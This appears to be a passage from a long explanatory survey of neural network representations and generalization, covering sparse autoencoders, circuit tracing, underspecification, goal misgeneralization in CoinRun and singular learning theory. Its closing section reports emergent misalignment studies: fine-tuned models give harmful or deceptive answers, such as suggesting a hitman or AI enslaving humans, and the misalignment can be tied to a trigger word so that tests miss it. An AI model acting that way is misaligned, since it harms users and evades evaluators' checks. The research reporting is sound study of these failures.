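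The toy features were also independent of each other, unlike those of real text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of words that occur together in internet text. They found that correlations between words lead to clusters of related meanings and to circles, especially with weight decay. The standard account, in which overlap is only noise for the network to filter out, does not explain these patterns.

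### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated ones, and researchers can't read the features off one neuron at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It works in four steps:

1. The input is an activation vector h with d numbers, taken from one layer of the model.
2. An encoder computes a code z = ReLU(Eh) with m numbers, called latents, where m is much larger than d.
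3. A decoder computes a reconstruction ĥ = Dz. Each column of D has length 1 and is a candidate feature direction.
4. Training adjusts E and D to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ. The second term is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Some versions, called TopK, instead keep only the k largest latents.

Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it. One success of this method is that Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping latents with similar directions.

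But the penalty favours codes with low total activation, which don't always match the true features. Suppose a model has one feature for words starting with L and a perpendicular one for lions, each with strength 1 on the word "lion". Using two separate latents gives a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the combined direction needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a special latent for "lion", and the latent for words starting with L stays off for that word with no apparent explanation.

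### What limits sparse autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the latents to make the partners as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. About 33,000 latents were learned from Pythia 160M, of which 42 percent were shared, compared with 30 percent of about 131,000 from Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared latents still had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so each run misses features that another run would find.

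*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a less discouraging explanation. Features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features matter little individually, but together they span low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. For example, two autoencoders can learn the same plane but different axes within it. If this explanation is right, researchers should trust the subspace more than any single latent in it.

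*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three types failed in the simplest setting. One of these, BatchTopK, reconstructed the activations well but recovered only 3 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the features in that setting but only 43 percent in a more varied one, where the autoencoders found almost only the most frequent features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

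Labels that sound sensible are weak evidence too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained autoencoders on tests of interpretability, classification and editing. It also cites studies in which simpler methods beat autoencoder latents. Plain logistic regression on the activations classified better, including when data was scarce or labels were noisy, and prompts and the difference between two average activations both steered models better. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier paper's claim that categories form regular polytopes in activation space. They showed that random concepts form the same shapes.

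Autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimates that when a reconstruction replaces the original activation in one layer, the model usually does only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The rise in loss can look small even so. By the refitted scaling formula, a rise from Chinchilla's 1.97 to 2.05 would cancel the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute. The unexplained part could easily include a rare skill such as comparing purchase dates.

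### Tracing circuits

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually draw it as a graph whose nodes are neurons, layers or autoencoder features. To find which nodes matter, they copy a node's activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

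Newer methods replace some of the model's layers with sparse, more readable substitutes and calculate how much each feature contributes to later features. If a feature has strength 2 and its output direction has a dot product of 0.3 with the input direction of a later feature, it contributes 0.6 to that feature. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a graph of these contributions to study how a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas on the path to "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

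Circuit analysis can also correct conclusions drawn from the geometry. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using ordinary base-10 addition, even though it represents them on a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. From the circle alone, we might have expected it to add by rotation, as the grokking circuit does for modular addition. The finding is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving a point on the circle changes which month enters the calculation, whichever method the model uses to add.

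However, a circuit built from sparse features inherits their errors. Bushnaq notes that studying such circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may further reduce the model's performance.

### When training forces networks to agree

Two networks trained from different starting weights rarely have identical activations, if only because their hidden neurons can be in a different order. But the training objective sometimes makes their representations the same up to a simple transformation.

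Simon and colleagues describe one case, neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020. Near the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer maps all examples of a class close to one point. The points for different classes form a regular simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart. With three classes they are 120 degrees apart, like the three features in two dimensions, and with ten classes the cosine between any two is −1/9. Later theory explains this arrangement as the minimum of the −ln p loss with a little weight decay. Networks that reach it share the same geometry, but that geometry reflects very little about the world, since cats end up exactly as far from dogs as from trucks.

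Identifiability theorems state more general conditions under which representations must match. The basic argument for a language model is short. The model gives token y a probability proportional to e^(h(x)·u(y)), where h(x) is the last-layer activation for the text x and u(y) is a vector for the token. Suppose a second model of the same width, with h′ and u′, assigns exactly the same probabilities. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities must then also be the same, so

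h(x)·(u(y) − u(z)) = h′(x)·(u′(y) − u′(z))

for every text x and all tokens y and z. If the differences between token vectors span the whole space in both models, it follows that h′(x) = Ah(x) for one fixed, invertible matrix A. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a related "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

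The argument covers only the last layer and requires the probabilities to match exactly. A can also stretch the space, which can change which points are close together. For example, (1, 0) is nearer to the origin than (0, 2), but if A stretches the first axis tenfold, (0, 2) becomes the nearer point.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks agree much more than these theorems require. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if one learns from images and another from text.

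Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test behind this claim. It uses 1,024 images, each paired with a text. The images go through vision models and the texts through language models. If two models represent the world alike, images that are close together in one should have texts that are close together in the other. There are two main ways to measure this:

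- Mutual nearest neighbours finds the ten closest items to each item in both models and reports the average share they have in common.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The test compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keeps the highest score. On both measures, better language models agreed more with vision models.

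Gröger and colleagues showed that size alone can raise these scores. With 1,024 items, two unrelated sets of random vectors get a CKA of about 0.16 if they have 192 dimensions, 0.50 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 with 8,192. Chance scores are lower when activations vary mainly along a few directions, as they usually do in real networks. For nearest neighbours, the chance score is about 1 percent regardless of the number of dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score is more likely to be high by luck.

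To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times and recalculated the highest score each time. They counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling would rarely produce. This table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the ability of the language model:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
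| Procrustes distance (fit after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Some weak global convergence may remain, given the correlation of 0.45. The agreement on neighbours is still remarkable for models trained on different kinds of data, and it also appeared between language models and large video models. But this agreement is coarse, and two networks could share it while computing their answers in very different ways.

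### Equal outputs, different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces an image. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display its entire behaviour as another image.

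One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which images would have offspring, while an evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and wiring of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered one that computes the same function. They then trained the same architecture from random weights with SGD to reproduce the skull.

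The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but their internal representations differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, the mouth and the overall shape. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden neurons show irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a weight distorts the image in meaningless ways.

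Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and entangled because unrelated concepts interfere with each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it harms generalization, creativity and later learning.

One objection is that the trained network might look orderly along different axes. Kumar and colleagues examined its principal components and changed its weights in random directions, but the disorder remained. Their evidence about language models is much weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such failures can disappear in larger models, but argue that their internal representations may still be fractured, which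 makes the hypothesis hard to refute from behaviour alone.

The two networks also differed in several ways at once. The evolved network grew its own wiring over many generations of human choices, while SGD received a fixed architecture and a single target. Later experiments have begun to separate these factors. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, randomized the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. The resulting network was partly organized, with many symmetric neurons. They also started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. Standard pruning to the same size did not help, and the method worked best at a particular depth for each image. Gradient descent can therefore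 find some of this structure if the architecture suits the image.

Human judgement may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by SGD, but it had no separate controls for features like the mouth or eyes.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more regular representations also improve learning. An autoencoder was trained to reconstruct a network's hidden activations, and the network was rewarded for making them easy to reconstruct. Picture-drawing networks became visibly more regular. A transformer learning division modulo 97 generalized after about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone. This is the best evidence so far that the organization of a representation matters for generalization,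 though it comes from a small arithmetic task. The step count covers only the transformer, so it leaves out the computation used to train the autoencoder.

All of this is consistent with the evidence that networks converge. The identifiability argument applies only when a network has at least as many independent outputs as its last layer has dimensions, and the skull networks have only three outputs. The Platonic test scores two networks by their best-matching pair of layers, so the two skull networks would get a nearly perfect score if the test included their output layers.

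### Deriving features and predicting interventions

Researchers still have no definition of a feature that they could apply before training a network. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, since it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a model discovers before people do. They preferred to count properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular. It also gives no way to calculate the features from the data and the update rule.

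Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, have done this calculation for one kind of feature. They start from a table M that records how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

Mᵢⱼ ≈ ln(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur together. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the names of the months, the entries depend almost entirely on how many months apart the two words are. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, which place the months on a circle.

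The four seasons are a small example, with an entry of 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.3 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. After subtracting the average, the first two coordinates of spring, summer, autumn and winter are (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (−0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71). These points lie on a circle in seasonal order. A third coordinate alternates between 0.32 and −0.32.

The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings and in large language models. The circle of months remains even when the researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. But the proof covers only word embeddings, and the base-10 addition in Llama shows that researchers can predict the geometry correctly without knowing how a model uses it.

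A claim about a representation should also predict what happens when someone changes it. Suppose researchers say that a direction in the support model encodes the number of days since purchase. Moving a message's representation along that direction from day 20 to day 40 should turn an approved refund into a refusal if the model follows the thirty-day rule, and change nothing if it always agrees. The same step should not change the answer to a question about opening hours, and a step of equal length in a random direction should have very little effect.

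With a full theory, researchers could make such predictions from the training data, the architecture and the update rule, before looking inside the network. They could also test more strictly whether two networks agree, since the same change to the same feature should then have the same effect in both.

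## Why one training objective can produce different behaviour

A training objective constrains a network's outputs only on the training inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, even if they differ on all other inputs.

Rare inputs have almost as little influence on the loss as missing ones. If two rules disagree on a share p of inputs, and a wrong answer there adds at most c to the loss, their expected losses differ by at most pc. Suppose one support question in 10,000 comes from a customer who wants a refund after more than thirty days. An archive of 20,000 questions would contain about two of these. A test set of 2,000 would have an 82 percent chance of containing none, in which case the rule "always agree to a refund" would score the same as "agree within thirty days".

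### Same recipe, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where relying on the wrong feature makes a model more accurate on that data. For example, one skin lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for that data would use it. We should therefore expect every training run to produce a model that fails on unmarked skin. With an underspecified procedure, runs that differ only in arbitrary details produce models that fail in different ways.

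To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models while changing little except the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained model. Then they tested all of them on ImageNet's validation images and on corrupted versions of the same images. The spread is the standard deviation across copies, in percentage points:

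| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |

With 50,000 test images, independent random errors would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so the 2.4 points on pixelated images reflect real differences between the models. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on standard ones. A copy's standard accuracy barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted images. The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its copies varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

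The same thing happened with a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies with different random starting weights and tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these 287 images than on the 3,712 standard test images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). A hospital that checked only the standard test score could not have known which copy would work with its new camera.

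### A shortcut whose strength depends on the seed

A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but is not what the designers wanted the model to use, such as grass when a classifier is meant to recognise cows. D'Amour and colleagues studied one in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are.

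The shortcut was to associate professions with a gender. The researchers compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model with no gender association for doctors should give both pairs the same similarity on average. They calculated the difference between the two similarities for many professions and correlated it with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

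The 100 models' test scores, measured as correlations with human judgements, ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but their correlations with the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In a second task, deciding which person a pronoun referred to, accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 percent and the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the result.

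Models that relied more on gender were not clearly more accurate, so a model did not need to rely on it heavily to get a good test score. But the correlation was positive in every model, so something common to all the runs, probably their training text, produced this reliance. The seed changed how strong it was.

### When skills carry over and goals do not

In reinforcement learning, goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Its only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

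In one experiment, agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. In tests with the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not favour either.

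In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and their agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because a policy that kept moving and jumping to the right at random got it in 55.5 percent, as many coins lie along the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding obstacles better. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

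"Go right" describes only part of what the agents learned. Each agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through. But the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

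Sometimes the training reward does not determine which behaviour is correct. In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. That is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to go by shape rather than colour, and the training reward was consistent with either.

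More varied training can help. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agents went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was placed near one corner during training, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for that corner until the reward's possible locations covered quite a large area. Nobody can calculate in advance how much variety a task needs, and designers can vary the coin's position only if they realize that position might matter.

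Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the path as an attempt to reach some goal, and the other treats it as the output of a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. If the agent gets little reward but its path is more probable under the goal explanation, its goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid world, a direct walk to the wrong square was about e¹⁶, or nine million, times as probable under the goal explanation as under the fixed-rule explanation. The fixed-rule explanation was better for a policy that wandered at random when it started in a new place. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

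Skills now carry over much further than they did in these games. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of unfamiliar interactive games with no stated rules or goal. When it launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one that preserved its reasoning between requests (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100 percent for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a special setup. Scores on the standard setup have also kept rising.

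These models can work out what an unfamiliar game rewards and then achieve it. Their scores don't show which goal a model will pursue when several fit its training equally well. Langosco and colleagues argue that this question matters more as models become more capable, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

### From data to structure to behaviour

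Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that explaining why networks trained on the same objective behave differently requires looking at how they compute their answers. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, which guides training towards particular internal algorithms. These algorithms determine what the network does on inputs unlike its training data. Developers who fine-tune a language model on chosen examples or human preferences directly change only the data, and they cannot tell from tests on data similar to the training data which algorithm they have produced.

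There is good evidence that the training data affect the order in which a model learns patterns. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first. Small language models learn which words commonly follow each other, then longer word sequences, and later more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

The last link in the argument, that a network's internal computation determines its behaviour, is true almost by definition. But different computations can produce the same behaviour. The evolved and trained skull networks were organized very differently and drew the same picture. To predict behaviour, researchers need a measure of structure that excludes harmless differences like these and detects the ones that would change answers on new inputs.

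Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough without any theory. They reply that early engineers built steam engines by tinkering too, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. The comparison gives a good reason to look for a theory, though it doesn't show that one exists for neural networks. The most precise form of their argument uses an existing theory of Bayesian learning.

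### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe has spent over two decades developing singular learning theory, which deals with models where many parameter settings can compute the same function. Its main quantity measures how quickly good parameter settings become scarce near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

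V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a low λ leaves the parameters more freedom, and in this sense it is simpler.

For one parameter with loss θ², the settings within ε of the minimum satisfy |θ| < √ε, so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss θ⁴, they satisfy |θ| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. An ordinary bowl with d parameters has λ = d/2. The network f(x) = abx has two parameters, but its perfect fits form the curve ab = 3, and only the distance from that curve affects the loss, so λ is 1/2 rather than the 1 of a two-dimensional bowl. λ is the same everywhere on the curve, including at (1.73, 1.73) and (30, 0.1), where the sharpness differs by a factor of 150. The local learning coefficient therefore avoids the objection that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the function.

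A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It gives every setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nℓ), where n is the number of examples and ℓ is the average loss. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Around a solution, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The whole region therefore gets a weight of roughly e^(−nℓ) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is

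nℓ + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest total gets the most probability.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by Δℓ, and a more accurate solution has a coefficient that is higher by Δλ. If the smaller terms that the formula leaves out cancel, the posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

With Δλ = 50 and Δℓ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the two solutions are level at about 54,500 examples:

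| Examples n | Penalty for higher loss, nΔℓ | Penalty for complexity, Δλ log n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 461 | Simple |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 576 | Accurate |

The support company could have a gap of 0.01 nats per example in average loss if one archived question in 500 were a late refund request and "always agree" added 5 nats of loss on each of those requests. An archive of 20,000 examples would then contain 40 late requests that the staff had refused. If the thirty-day rule's λ were 50 higher (an invented figure), the posterior would still put more weight on "always agree" with that many examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude more generally that training may lead to the wrong solution even when the right one has the lowest possible loss.

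The original archive contains no late requests, so both rules have the same loss on it. The posterior then gives more weight to the rule with the lower λ, and more data of the same kind only increases that weight.

### Does SGD behave like the posterior?

The formula describes Bayesian learning, but people train networks with SGD or its variants. The posterior changes with the number of examples, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point, and nobody has proved that the two reach the same solutions. In the experiments on parameter-space volume, the solutions found by gradient descent also generalized better than a typical solution that fits the training data perfectly.

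Some papers do not address this gap. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) describes training as a constant trade-off between loss and λ, which is the claim that needs evidence.

The best evidence comes from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y) to predict each y from the earlier pairs. Each x is a list of eight numbers, and y equals t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, comes from a fixed list of M vectors and stays the same throughout a sequence.

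A transformer can do this well in two ways. It can memorize the list and give more weight to the tasks that fit the pairs so far, which is the best possible method for the training data. Or it can use ridge regression, which estimates t without the list and so also works for new tasks. As M grows, memorizing requires more complexity and gives a smaller advantage in loss. The formula therefore suggests that transformers should memorize straight away when M is small, switch from ridge regression to memorizing when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a long time when M is large.

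In the experiments, transformers trained on very few tasks went directly to memorizing them. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their loss on new tasks fell and later rose. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated λ by adding small random disturbances to the trained parameters and measuring how much the loss rose on average. For the memorizing transformers, λ increased with M and began to exceed the value for ridge regression at about the same M at which the detour began to appear.

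The match is only qualitative, however. The formula predicts that transformers will always end up memorizing, but those trained on many tasks never stopped using ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether this was due to limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. The estimates of λ also unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. For ridge regression, the researchers took λ from fully trained transformers with large M rather than from the transformers that used ridge regression only temporarily.

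Other mechanisms could produce the same order of events. Deep linear networks also learn simple structure first, and the equations for their training don't involve a posterior. Grokking goes the opposite way, from a complex solution to a simpler one with equal loss, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the basic trade-off doesn't explain it. The results support the idea that loss and λ both influence training, but they don't show that SGD follows the Bayesian formula.

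Researchers can still use the posterior as a measuring tool without assuming that SGD samples from it. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a Bayesian model restricted to the neighbourhood of the parameters that training has reached. This approach describes the solution training reached, but does not explain why training reached it.

### Choosing data to get a particular solution

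Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to run the chain from data to structure in reverse, by calculating which data would produce a chosen structure. They first measure how properties of the posterior near a trained solution, such as its λ, would change if particular examples had slightly more weight. These responses form a matrix χ. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples and dμ lists the resulting changes in the properties, then

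dμ = χ dh

The pseudoinverse of χ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in the properties.

Researchers first targeted the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. In a transformer with 3 million parameters, they changed how much the relevant tokens counted in the loss. With a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With four times the usual weight, it formed earlier, and models often had three attention heads that do the copying instead of one or two. This is only a mild test, because training that ignores repeated phrases does little to reward a model for learning to repeat them.

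In their second, more informative experiment, transformers had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Checking the nesting and comparing the counts therefore gave the same answer on every training example, and only the omitted strings could reveal which rule a model had learned.

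Wang and Murfet used χ to find examples that should make one solution more complex than the other. One kind was "almost nested", such as "(())))", a correct string with two closing brackets added. Both rules reject it. They then trained 100 models on each set of data, combining 10 seeds with 10 orderings of the examples:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
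| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

With more almost nested strings, λ rose for the nesting solution and hardly changed for the counting solution, as Wang and Murfet had predicted. All 100 models learned to count. The almost equal strings lowered λ for both solutions, and more so for nesting, although Wang and Murfet had expected them to raise it for counting. More models learned nesting, as intended, but not because of the predicted rise in λ. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

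The randomly placed coins in CoinRun helped because "go right" no longer earned full reward. The added bracket strings fitted both rules equally well, yet they still changed which rule the models learned. But using this method still requires knowing about the ambiguity. To choose the strings, Wang and Murfet measured 30 trained models that ranged from pure counting to pure nesting. The support company would similarly need some models that follow the thirty-day rule and some that always agree, and if it already had a model that follows the rule, it could use that one.

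The original runs are also hard for the Bayesian account to explain. When two solutions have equal loss, the formula gives posterior odds of n^Δλ. With 100,000 examples, a difference in λ of just 1 would mean odds of 100,000 to 1, so nearly every run should learn the same rule. But while most models learned to count, a substantial minority learned nesting. The terms missing from the formula might explain some of this variation, but the starting weights or the order of the examples probably matter too.

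### Predicting the outcome of a run

A successful theory would use the data, the objective and the rest of the training recipe to predict which of two equally good solutions a run will reach. The bracket task would be a good place to start. Theorists would receive a new mixture of strings and a new architecture, and would publish the percentage of runs they expect to learn nesting. Another team would then train the models. Wang and Murfet's method can predict whether a change in the data will raise or lower this percentage, but not the percentage itself.

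Predicting individual runs is harder. If each model follows one rule cleanly, always guessing "counting" will be right for about 69 percent of runs on the original data, so a theory has to do better than that. Combining every seed with every ordering, as Wang and Murfet did, can show whether the outcome depends mainly on the starting weights or on the order of the examples. If it depends on small details of the order, researchers may be able to predict only the odds of each outcome, unless they know the order and can calculate its effects.

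In the bracket task, researchers also knew both rules beforehand. For the support model, a theory would have to predict from the archive and the training recipe that "always agree" and "agree within thirty days" are both likely, and how likely each is. The company could test the prediction by training the model twenty times with different seeds and asking each copy for a refund on day 45.

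## How fine-tuning and reward change behaviour they never scored

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In the bracket experiment, researchers could name the competing rules before training began, but these side effects surprised the people who found them, and nobody can predict them reliably.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the researchers found by accident and first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code. Every answer in the training data contained a security hole and no comment about it. Afterwards, as expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests.

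The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and they left out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or deceptive ones that its developers did not intend, 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. One misaligned answer from the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and another proposed that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

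They compared the model with three controls:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code.
- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code, with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching.

None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The teaching control is the most informative, because the training loss scored the same code in both cases and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model's behaviour depends on the intention the answers imply, which is helpful when someone provides insecure code on request but not when they slip it in unasked.

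The effect is stronger when a question resembles the training data. Asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate of misaligned answers in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. Researchers can also make the misalignment appear only when the prompt contains a trigger word, so a test without that word would miss it.

Stopping fine-tuning early does not teach a model the skill without the side effect. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, every ten steps during fine-tuning. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their preference for harmful answers. Their coding had begun to differ earlier but was still changing at that point.

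### Traits that pass through numbers

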